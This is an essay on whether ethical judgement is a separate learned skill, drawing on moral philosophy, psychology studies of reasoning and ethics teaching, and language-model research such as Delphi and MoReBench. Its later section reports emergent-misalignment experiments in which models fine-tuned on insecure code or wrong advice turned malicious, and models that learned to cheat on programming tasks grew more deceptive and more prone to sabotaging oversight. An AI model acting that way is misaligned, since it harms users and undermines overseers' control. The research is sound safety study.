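Hybrid systems, which combine a general model with specialised tools, support the case for separate competences when a tool does something the general model can't. They support it less when the tool only saves effort, as a calculator does for someone who can already do long division. In both cases, it is mostly the general model that chooses the tools and checks their output, and a collection of narrow programs would have nothing to do that job.

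## How people weigh ethical and practical reasons

A hospital's general model may have to decide whether a doubtful result from a scanning program justifies waking the surgeon. The scanning program can't settle that, because the decision also depends on how tired the surgeon is, how much a delay would harm the patient and whether someone promised the family an answer tonight. People weigh reasons like these in medicine, business and family life, which makes weighing look like one general ability. But nobody is born knowing how much a promise matters, so people also seem to learn how to weigh reasons.

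How people weigh ethical and practical reasons is hard to explain under all three positions. If each domain has its own competence, it isn't clear which one compares a medical reason with a financial one. If there is one general learner, very clever people ought to have good judgement, and plenty of them don't. If people have to study every subject, it isn't clear where they studied this one, since few schools teach it.

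### Ross and pro tanto reasons

A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. The idea owes a lot to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who called such reasons "prima facie duties" in *The Right and the Good* (1930). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this the most innovative part of his theory. His list includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone. According to Michigan Tech's course notes, *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, he claimed only that the list was accurate as far as it went.

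Ross imagined someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could instead help the victims of an accident. He thought this person should break the promise, but that it still counts for something. The person should explain this to the friend, and perhaps make it up to them, which wouldn't be necessary if the accident had cancelled the promise.

Ross denied that there is an algorithm for finding the most pressing duty, as McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics*. People can only think about the considerations in favour of each option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* therefore describes him as believing in general principles about which considerations count, but not about what to do overall. On his account, a pupil could learn from a book which considerations count, but not how to weigh them.

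McNaughton and Rawling add that Ross never counted self-interest among the considerations to be weighed. The surgeon's need for sleep would count when a colleague decides whether to ring her, because sparing her helps someone, but her own wish to stay in bed would not count when she decides whether to get up. Hardly anyone weighs reasons like that, so Ross's theory is a better guide to conflicts between ethical reasons than between ethical and practical ones.

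### One case under three rules

Numbers make it easier to see what a rule for weighing does, though Ross didn't use them. Suppose a woman on her way to meet a friend, as she promised, finds an injured stranger. The promise has a weight of 5. The stranger's need has a weight of 4, and the fact that the woman is the nearest person has a weight of 2.

| Rule | Keep the promise | Help the stranger | Verdict |
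|---|---|---|---|
| Add the weights | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Help |
| Count the reasons | 1 | 2 | Help |
| Go by the single weightiest reason | 5 | 4 | Keep the promise |

Two of these rules depend on how she divides up her reasons. If she lists giving her word (3) and the friend's disappointment (2) separately, each side has two reasons and the weightiest single reason is now the stranger's need, even though the situation hasn't changed. Adding the weights still gives 6 against 5.

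Adding is also flawed, because it makes being nearest worth 2 whatever else is true. If the stranger were sitting on a bench in perfect health, the need would be 0, but adding would still give 2 points to "helping". It makes more sense to multiply the need by 1.5 for being nearest, which gives 6 in the original case and 0 for the stranger on the bench.

### What fraud does to a promise

Suppose the friend obtained the promise by fraud. He said he was seriously ill and needed company, but he wanted somebody to pay for his lunch. With fixed weights, none of the verdicts change. Going by the weightiest reason still favours the promise. Adding the weights still favours the stranger, but only because being nearest adds weight to that side. If another passer-by is closer, adding favours the promise by 5 to 4, although most people would say that the promise no longer has any force.

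She could try counting the fraud as a reason of weight 5 against keeping the promise. That works here, but a more serious promise of weight 8 would keep 3 points, and a trivial one of weight 1 would end up at −4, as though she had a duty to break it. The fraud has to act on the promise itself:

$$w = p(1-f)$$

Here $p$ is the promise's normal weight, and $f$ is 1 if there was fraud and 0 otherwise. Fixed weights don't capture this because they give a reason the same force regardless of the other facts.

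The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons of every kind depend on context. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. A fact can even become a reason for the opposite conclusion. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think it is blue. According to Hooker's *Introduction* (2013) to a volume on Dancy's work, Dancy concludes that moral reasoning can do without universal principles and is better off without them.

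In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp objects that examples like these don't involve ultimate reasons. The ultimate reason to return the book may be that people should have what belongs to them, which always favours the owner, whether the lender or the library. Crisp also thinks that an animal's suffering always counts against the act that causes it. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity defends a middle view, on which some considerations count differently from case to case and others don't.

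If context could change reasons in any way, nobody could learn good judgement, just as nobody could learn an arbitrary triage rule. But if each fact has a weight and each pair of facts can adjust the total, someone judging cases with thirty yes-or-no facts has to learn only 465 numbers. People often agree about moral problems that are new to them, so context probably changes reasons in fairly regular ways, even if nobody can list all those ways.

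### Reasons as default rules

The philosopher John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) states such regularities without numbers. It derives reasons from default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. For example, we conclude by default that a bird flies, but withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the bird is a penguin. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes a conclusion. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* traces this kind of logic to Raymond Reiter.

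The woman's problem needs two defaults:

$$\delta_1:\ \text{I promised} \to \text{keep the promise} \qquad\qquad \delta_2:\ \text{someone is injured} \to \text{help}$$

She first checks which defaults apply. Both do, but she can't follow both, so she compares their priority. If $\delta_2$ ranks higher, it defeats $\delta_1$ and she helps. If neither ranks higher, the logic permits either choice, which seems to fit someone who can't decide.

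The fraud brings in a third default:

$$\delta_3:\ \text{the promise was obtained by fraud} \to \text{set } \delta_1 \text{ aside}$$

If a promise was obtained by fraud, it no longer counts as a reason to keep it, however highly the promise ranks. Philosophers call this undercutting. The fraud doesn't itself become a reason to help a stranger. Default rules can also set priorities between reasons. One rule might rank helping first if the stranger is bleeding heavily, and another might rank the promise first if the stranger only has a scratched knee.

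Horty uses his account to examine Dancy's argument. In this example, a promise is a reason to act in one context but not in another, although the defaults are all general and stay the same. So this variation alone doesn't show that morality has no principles. Dancy can still reply that the list of defaults would never be complete, because besides fraud it would have to cover threats, misunderstandings, changed circumstances and a friend who would rather cancel.

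Ranking reasons also makes it harder to combine them. If need and being nearest are separate defaults that both rank below the promise, the promise takes priority, just as it did under the rule of the weightiest reason. For the two together to override the promise, somebody has to write another default for an injured stranger when nobody else is closer. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, treat how reasons combine as a separate topic. Reasons can't always be added together, since heat and rain might each be a reason not to go running, while rain on a hot day is pleasant.

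Like the General Problem Solver, the logic applies one procedure to every subject, and somebody has to supply the rules. It works for promises as well as for beliefs about penguins, but it doesn't determine whether people get their rules from lessons, experience or both.

### Judgement as a skill

Aristotle thought that people acquire good judgement mainly through experience and upbringing. He observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good at mathematics but don't seem to become practically wise, because practical wisdom requires knowing particular cases, and that takes time. He also wrote that people become just by acting justly, much as builders learn by building.

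Weighing ethical and practical reasons is a competence that applies across domains. Aristotle said that a practically wise person deliberates well about living well as a whole, not about one part of it such as health. He also said that only long practice produces this judgement. People in the AI debate don't usually combine these two claims.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also ties good judgement to experience of particular settings, but for a different reason. He argues that people often decide well with simple rules, or heuristics, that suit their surroundings. One, which he calls tallying, is to count reasons. Another, take-the-best, resembles going by the weightiest reason. People compare the options on the most reliable clue and consider the next clue only if there is a tie.

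If all reasons weigh the same, counting them always agrees with adding their weights. Going by the weightiest reason always agrees with adding if the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, because the first exceeds the other three together. In the woman's case the weights are 5, 4 and 2, which suit neither shortcut perfectly, and the rules give different answers.

A simple rule can even beat weighted adding when people have to estimate the weights from experience. A nurse who has seen 20 patients and tries to estimate a separate weight for each of ten symptoms will partly be fitting chance features of those cases. If she just counts symptoms, she avoids this error because she has no weights to estimate. In the Daily Nous guest post *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students* (2026), a philosopher draws a similar practical conclusion. He describes dropping expected utility and the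 rules of logic and probability from his classes because students find them too demanding to use. He now teaches strategies that are reliable, easy and useful.

Heuristics are easiest to defend where somebody can check the answers, as in Gigerenzer's tests on which of two cities is larger. Nobody can check the woman's decision that way. She may feel sure that she chose well, but that could be only because she followed the habits of the people who raised her.

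The best argument for treating judgement as a skill is that people have to notice which facts matter before they can weigh them. A hospital receptionist with perfect logic and no experience might hear the brother mention his mother's confusion and carry on talking about the quarrel. Even if the hospital gives her a rule to report serious symptoms, she has to recognise that this one is serious. If it gives her a second rule for applying the first, she will need judgement to apply that one too.

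Someone who believes in general reasoning can reply that experience supplies premises in every subject. The receptionist doesn't know that sudden confusion can be an emergency, but once she learns this, she can reason from it like anyone else. This reply is convincing for sudden confusion, but less so for the many small signs that experienced people respond to without being able to list them.

### Reasoning from moral premises

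On the rival view, ethical reasoning differs from other reasoning only in its premises. In his basic argument for vegetarianism, for example, James Rachels starts from the premise that causing pain is wrong unless there is a good enough reason. Factory farming causes animals a great deal of pain, and enjoying the taste of meat isn't a good enough reason. He concludes that people should stop supporting factory farming by buying the meat.

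The first premise treats pain as a pro tanto reason, meaning one that a good enough opposing reason could outweigh. A hospital manager could argue about money in the same way. Spending needs a good enough reason, this scanner is expensive, and having the newest model isn't a good enough reason. Anyone who can follow one argument can follow the other, even though their conclusions are unrelated.

The best argument for this view is that it explains how people can criticise their own upbringing. Aristotle defended slavery, and a well-brought-up man of his class could have understood what he owed his friends without seeing that slaves had similar claims. More practice on the cases his society gave him might only have reinforced this. General reasoning would let him question his upbringing by asking what difference between himself and a slave could justify treating them differently.

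A defender of judgement as a skill can answer that the argument works only if someone sees the slave's suffering as relevant. People can hold a principle for centuries without noticing whom it covers, and meeting someone or hearing their story may change that faster than a syllogism would. Rachels's second and third premises also need judgement, since logic can't determine how much the taste of meat is worth. The two views agree on more than their defenders tend to admit, and differ mainly over how much judgement is still needed once the premises are in place. Studies of teaching give some evidence about that.

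### What logic courses do, and what rules about permission do

If people weigh reasons by general reasoning, we might expect a course in logic to help them do it better. Psychologists often measure everyday logic with a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the A and the 7, but few people choose both.

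People do much better when the same puzzle concerns permission. In one version, a health official at Manila airport has to check that every passenger entering the country has been inoculated against cholera. One side of each form shows whether the passenger is entering or in transit, and the other lists their inoculations. The official has to turn over the form marked "entering" and the form that lists only typhoid.

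Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak explain the difference by a "permission schema", a set of rules that people use whenever an action requires a precondition. Cheng and Holyoak (1989), in *On the natural selection of reasoning theories*, set out four of them:

1. If someone is to take the action, they must satisfy the precondition.
2. If they don't take the action, they needn't satisfy it.
3. If they satisfy it, they may take the action.
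4. If they don't satisfy it, they must not take the action.

The first and fourth rules pick out the two forms that need checking. The schema also applies outside airports. In Cheng and Holyoak's *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (1985), about 60 percent of people solved a version that mentioned only "action A" and "precondition P", compared with about 20 percent for the cards.

In 1986 Cheng, Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tried teaching both kinds of rule. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) reports that neither an intensive session on conditional rules nor a whole course in logic improved performance on such puzzles, but a brief lesson on obligations did. According to a grant summary on Grantome, lessons on obligation schemas still helped after a week or two, whereas teaching formal rules didn't help even immediately.

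A single type of puzzle is a narrow test of a logic course. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) found that undergraduate logic courses transferred to a range of verbal reasoning problems. *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* (Nisbett) reports that two years of graduate philosophy did not improve people's conditional reasoning but made them better at some syllogisms and at finding damaging counterarguments.

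The permission schema applies across subjects but is narrower than logic, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three positions. It also covers only part of moral judgement. Its rules can establish that a passenger has broken a requirement, but not whether to admit him anyway because his child is ill.

### Teaching people to weigh costs

Nisbett's group has also studied how people weigh money they have already spent. Suppose you have bought tickets to a basketball game in another city. The star player is out, the opponents are weak and it has started to snow. Many people think they should go because they have paid. Economists say that the money is gone either way, so only the pleasure of the game and the trouble of the drive should count.

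This "sunk cost" rule works rather like the default about fraud, in that people who follow it set the ticket price aside instead of giving it less weight. People can learn it quickly. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) randomly assigned some people to a short lesson on such rules, which changed both their reasoning and what they said they did. Nisbett adds that sessions took less than an hour. When researchers posing as pollsters contacted students two weeks later, the trained students still used the rules more than the others did, on questions that looked nothing like the ones in the lesson.

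This is the best evidence here that people can learn a general rule for weighing and apply it across domains, but it covers only a couple of rules with agreed answers. Nisbett also reports that students who had taken one economics course used these rules no more than students who had taken none, so how the rules are taught seems to matter.

He argues that using the rules makes people better off, because professors who use them earn more and students who use them get better grades than their admission test scores predict. These are correlations, and hard-working students might both get better grades and think more carefully about choices. Pay is also a poor measure of how well someone weighs reasons when one of those reasons is a promise.

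### Two years of law, medicine, psychology or chemistry

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested whether long study of a subject changes reasoning about everyday life. At the University of Michigan, they tested graduate students in their first term and retested 77 law students, 87 medical students, 24 psychologists and 18 chemists at the start of their third year. The questions included the Manila puzzle and a baseball puzzle about why players who lead the league after two weeks never keep up their averages. (Partly, they were lucky.)

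Psychology and medical students improved at statistical reasoning and at spotting flaws in evidence, but law and chemistry students didn't. All but the chemistry students improved at conditional puzzles. Taking the test twice can't explain the gains, because 129 other medical students who repeated it after about six weeks scored no higher.

The researchers then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. These are the percentages of correct answers, adjusted for admission test scores:

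| Students | Statistics and evidence, first year | Third year | Conditional puzzles, first year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social branches | 40.5 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| Chemistry | 29.0 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

The 24-point gain in the top row is large, but it compares different people. The falls in the second row weren't statistically significant, and there were only eight or nine students in each year. Chemistry is also a weaker test at Michigan, where nearly half the students had dropped out.

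Lehman and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people practise in each field. Chemists mostly study causes that always produce their effects, while medical students often deal with uncertain ones. Their teachers ask them whether a particular test is worth its cost for a particular patient, given how often the test is wrong. This is close to weighing practical reasons, and medical students do it repeatedly on realistic cases.

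These results are more encouraging about transfer than those from the experiments with chess and music lessons. They suggest that people learn general rules best by using them on many messy problems within a subject. This supports both sides of the argument about judgement, because the rules are general but people learn them by practising on cases. None of the questions asked students to weigh a duty against a practical disadvantage, so the study doesn't show whether people learn to weigh moral reasons in the same way.

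### Ethics professors

If practice at reasoning from moral premises improves moral conduct, ethics professors should behave unusually well. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about eight issues, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. For some of these, they could also check behaviour directly.

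The ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. The results on meat are the most striking. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of other professors. But the groups showed no statistically significant differences in whether they said they had eaten meat at their last evening meal.

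Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see this as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the idea that general reasoning explains *judgement*, because the ethicists did judge differently. They may have weighed the reasons well and still eaten meat. This fits Aristotle's view that good conduct takes training of habits and desires as well as sound argument.

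The ethics professors also chose their field. People who find moral questions puzzling, or who worry about their own conduct, may be more likely to study ethics, and nobody knows how these professors would have behaved if they hadn't studied it. To find out what effect ethics teaching has, researchers have to assign people to receive it.

### One class about eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the other read one on giving to charity. Each group could watch a related video and then had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers later obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

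Before the class, 52 percent of purchases large enough to be a meal contained meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 percent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent among those who had discussed charity. In a questionnaire, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, an early account in Daily Nous, reports no sign that meat-eating rose again during the two months of data.

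The researchers disagree about why it worked. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence most, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned being vegetarian. He ranked the emotional effect of the video second and rational argument last. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer thought rational argument might have played a larger role. Nina Strohminger, who wasn't a coauthor, couldn't rule out some unknown difference between the groups.

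A later study makes the video look less important. In Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 730 students read Rachels's argument and discussed it, and half also saw footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, with no difference between those who saw the footage and those who didn't. Meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of their campus purchases, and may have fallen further among those who saw the footage. But every student both read the argument and discussed it, so the study can't separate the argument's effect from social influence.

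One class changed what students bought, though a career in ethics apparently changes little. One possible explanation is that many of the students were hearing the argument for the first time, while the professors had had years to get used to it or find replies to it. A campus restaurant also makes it easy to order something else.

Students in the charity group also spent a class discussing ethics, but they kept buying as much meat as before. This is unsurprising, since their discussion wasn't about meat, but it suggests that the meat class taught students something about meat, with no sign that they got better at weighing reasons in general. Researchers could test for a general improvement by giving both groups an unrelated conflict, such as the promise and the injured stranger, though they would first have to agree on what counts as a better answer.

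## Whether models learn ethical judgement as a separate skill

Students who agree that factory farming is wrong may still buy a burger, and a model can show a similar gap between what it knows is right and what it does. Suppose a man tells a hospital's model that his mother is confused and that his sister wants to keep her at home. The model may know that the mother needs a doctor, but to advise him well, it also has to weigh the danger to her against his sister's reasons. If it can send an ambulance, it has to send one when she needs it. Training could improve a model's moral knowledge without improving how it weighs reasons or acts, and most studies measure only one of the three.

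### Delphi and its moral textbook

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere tried teaching a model ethics as a separate subject. Their paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), described Delphi, which took a short description of a situation and gave a verdict such as "it's rude". They started with a version of Google's T5 language model that had been further trained on common-sense questions, then trained it on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements from crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans. Delphi often adjusted its verdicts sensibly to context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

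Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, compared Delphi with general models on judgements it hadn't seen:

| Model | Agreement with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 with example judgements in its prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

Delphi's developers concluded that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, but these figures support that less strongly than they seem to. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from at most 30 examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, so it must already have learned much of what the test required. Delphi reached about 87 percent when trained on a thousandth of its data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements. The test also came from the same collection as Delphi's training data, so part of its lead may come from having learned these particular crowdworkers'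 habits. All four scores measure only how well a model knows what one group of Americans would say.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to Delphi's website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children. When Jiang and colleagues tested whether its verdicts upheld 38 human rights for 213 groups of people, it failed in 1.3 percent of cases overall, but in about 6 percent for groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people.

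Some of Delphi's mistakes seem to come from failing to weigh benefits against harms. Jiang and colleagues give the example of Delphi approving of genocide if it creates jobs. A person can compare the benefit with the harm and reject the idea at once, but Delphi had learned verdicts, mostly on ordinary situations, and had no explicit procedure for making such comparisons.

Delphi's developers said it described people's moral views without endorsing them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that a system which hands out moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. A description of people's views can include their disagreements, but a system asked for advice has to give an answer.

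Jiang and colleagues later trained a version on further judgements about social justice and difficult trade-offs, which reduced failures on the human-rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. They also built a hybrid that added explicit reasoning steps. But by then general chat models had largely replaced the separate ethics model, much as they overtook early medical models. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that pretraining, human feedback and training to follow instructions were enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning.

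### Moral knowledge from ordinary text

Models seem to learn a lot about morality in pretraining. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) summarises two earlier studies by Reblitz-Richardson. In one, a simple classifier could tell moral from neutral content using the activity of a model's earliest layer, and the classifier's accuracy stopped rising early in pretraining. In the other, moral content was spread evenly across the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, so no single expert handled ethics. These results show that the models could distinguish text about morality from other text, but not that they could judge what is right.

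Post-training still makes a large difference to verdicts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) found that models that had only been pretrained did much worse than their chatbot versions on ETHICS, a test of moral verdicts. The researchers tried a method that uses no human labels and relies on how well a model's own answers fit together. It beat every alternative except training on people's judgements. Some of the gap must therefore have come from knowledge the models already had but didn't use, as with much of the mathematics that reinforcement learning brings out. The rest may need teaching, since human labels still helped more.

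### Scoring how a model weighs reasons

A correct verdict can come from a bad argument or a lucky guess, so newer tests look at the reasoning. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight $p$ from −3 to +3, and a model satisfies a negative one by avoiding whatever it describes. The score is in essence the weighted share of criteria that the model's reasoning satisfies:

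$$s = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{satisfied}} |p_j|}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

For the brother's request, the experts might want a model to recognise a possible emergency (+3), explain why getting help comes before settling the quarrel (+3) and acknowledge the sister's worries (+2), but not to suggest tricking her (−2). Reasoning that meets every criterion except the second would score 7 out of 10.

Across 14 models, the reasoning did best on avoiding harmful advice, which companies train heavily, meeting on average 81 percent of those criteria. It met 53 percent of the criteria about identifying what matters. It did worst on weighing the considerations, meeting only 48 percent of the criteria about how they fit together and which should give way. But experts who tried to write high-quality answers of about 500 words averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1, so good reasoning doesn't have to meet every criterion.

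*MoReBench* also compared these scores with the models' results on tests of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and the researchers concluded that ability in those areas can't predict moral reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does well in mathematics and programming contests, met only 27 percent of the criteria for weighing moral considerations.

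That conclusion is too strong for 14 models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.67. All 14 were also capable reasoning models, and a link with general ability is hard to see in a group whose ability varies so little. The researchers also graded the reasoning that models produced before their final answers, and for models such as Gemini they usually had only a summary of it. A poor summary could lower the score of a model that had reasoned well.

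### Listing considerations and using them

Zhu and Lazar used the same dilemmas to separate knowledge from weighing. They asked models to do what the experts had done, which was to write criteria for judging an answer, and checked how much of the experts' list each model's list covered. They compared this with how well the same models' ordinary answers met the experts' criteria:

| Model | Experts' criteria covered by its list | Score of its ordinary answers |
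|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

When asked to list the relevant considerations, the three large models covered only about 3 points more of the experts' criteria than the four small ones, but their ordinary answers scored about 15 points higher. Small models can apparently identify most of the considerations, but larger ones are better at using them in an answer. This is evidence that moral reasoning is related to general ability, but general ability may not be the cause, because the large models have also had more and better post-training, some of it about good conduct.

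The listing test may be too easy, because a long list of general worries will probably match many criteria in any dilemma. Mistral 7B, an old, small model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on it. Zhu and Lazar make a better case that the original benchmark was too harsh. They found that 44 percent of the experts' sets of criteria broke *MoReBench*'s own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those sets raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

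*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training a model to be helpful lowered its score by 25.5 points on 67 English questions about moral reasoning under uncertainty. Training on code improved moral reasoning in English, but the gain didn't carry over to Hindi, partly because the models differed in how well they kept to the language of the question. Because the gain depended on the language, it is unlikely to be a general improvement in weighing reasons.

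*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded 13 models' moral explanations on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment to reasoning from universal principles. None of the eight language measures it tested reliably predicted a model's stage on the scale. But several of those measures, such as response length and sentence count, reflect style more than ability, and 13 models are too few to separate the effects of all eight.

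### Performance and competence

Even when a model gives a well-weighed answer, it might be imitating similar answers in its training text. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others therefore distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them *because of* the considerations that matter. They think competence is better evidence of how a model will behave in new cases, and propose tests to break a model's judgement as well as tests to confirm it.

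In the hospital case, one such test might change the brother's tone from calm to furious, which shouldn't affect whether his mother needs a doctor. Another might add that she has just woken from an anaesthetic, which could change the answer. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and others in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. A model that fails this way may know all the relevant considerations but weigh them badly.

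Most tests also make the morally relevant considerations easy to find. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise the heavy use of prepackaged scenarios. A 200-word scenario written as a dilemma contains little except morally relevant facts. At the front desk, the mother's confusion might come up once in ten minutes of complaints about the sister. A model that weighs reasons perfectly will still give bad advice if it misses that remark.

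### Bad code, bad conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards it gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The finding concerns how the model behaves more than what it knows about ethics or how it weighs considerations.

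In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions, with correct answers, subtly wrong ones and obviously wrong ones. They then asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

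Training a model on wrong answers from any of the domains made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers from the same domains didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The OpenAI team tested whether the new training had caused broad misalignment simply by erasing the model's training to refuse harmful requests. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never had this refusal training. It initially gave misaligned replies 7 percent of the time, all in a few narrow areas, but it too became broadly misaligned after learning from wrong answers. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in another model, which received only a score for each answer and never saw a bad example to copy.

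More realistic training had a weaker effect. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they weren't broadly misaligned. About 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

Training a model on bad car maintenance advice affected more than its advice about cars, which would be unexpected if models stored conduct separately for each domain. Similarly, training on wrong mathematics changed how a model talked about crime. Skills carry over much less evenly. For example, logic training barely helped a small model with other puzzles. These results suggest that a model's conduct depends on something that many domains share.

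### One character, many domains

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that narrow training changes which one it imitates. A simplified version uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a model starts with a 1 percent chance of writing as a villain and a 99 percent chance of writing as a helpful assistant. A villain would give insecure code 90 percent of the time, and an assistant 5 percent. After $n$ insecure answers, the odds of a villain are

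$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.05}\right)^n$$

One insecure answer raises the chance that the answers come from a villain from 1 to about 15 percent, and three raise it to about 98 percent. A villain behaves badly in every domain, so the model's advice on money gets worse too. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, an assistant would be about as likely as a villain to supply it, so the ratio in brackets is close to 1 and the odds barely change. This would explain why the reason for the request mattered.

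Measurements inside models fit the general idea, although training doesn't follow this exact calculation. The OpenAI team split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after harmful training. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest influence. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Some reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona before answering.

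Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar in four openly available models. Changing a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned replies up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that models trained separately on different bad examples changed internally in nearly the same direction.

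Broad misalignment may have explanations other than a shared character. It may be easier for training to reach than the narrow rule "be bad only about cars", as one group cited in that paper suggests. Training may also change whatever its examples and the test questions have in common. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the model's internal changes on the training prompts and on the test prompts. They also found that the model's activity before the harmful training partly predicted which questions would produce misalignment. Misalignment varied from question to question, so conduct isn't completely unified either.

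Emergent misalignment is also weak evidence about moral knowledge. If harmful training had destroyed GPT-4o's moral knowledge, 200 examples could hardly have restored it. The model more likely kept that knowledge but stopped acting on it. The experiment also doesn't show that someone with a good character weighs reasons well, since a decent receptionist can still misjudge an emergency.

### A separate teacher for alignment

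Some companies still train good conduct in a separate run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training two specialist models from the same earlier model. One, the agentic teacher, learned programming, mathematics and long tasks with software tools, and the other, the alignment teacher, learned safety, accuracy, following instructions and helpfulness. The company then distilled both into one student model.

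The alignment teacher's training overlapped heavily with the agentic teacher's. Nearly 58 percent of its example answers were ones the agentic teacher was also trained on, and fewer than 2 percent were about safety. Its principles were ranked by importance, with safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant holding without exception and helpfulness serving as a default that instructions could change. Reflection AI says that the principles often conflict, so this teacher had to learn to weigh them as well as follow rules.

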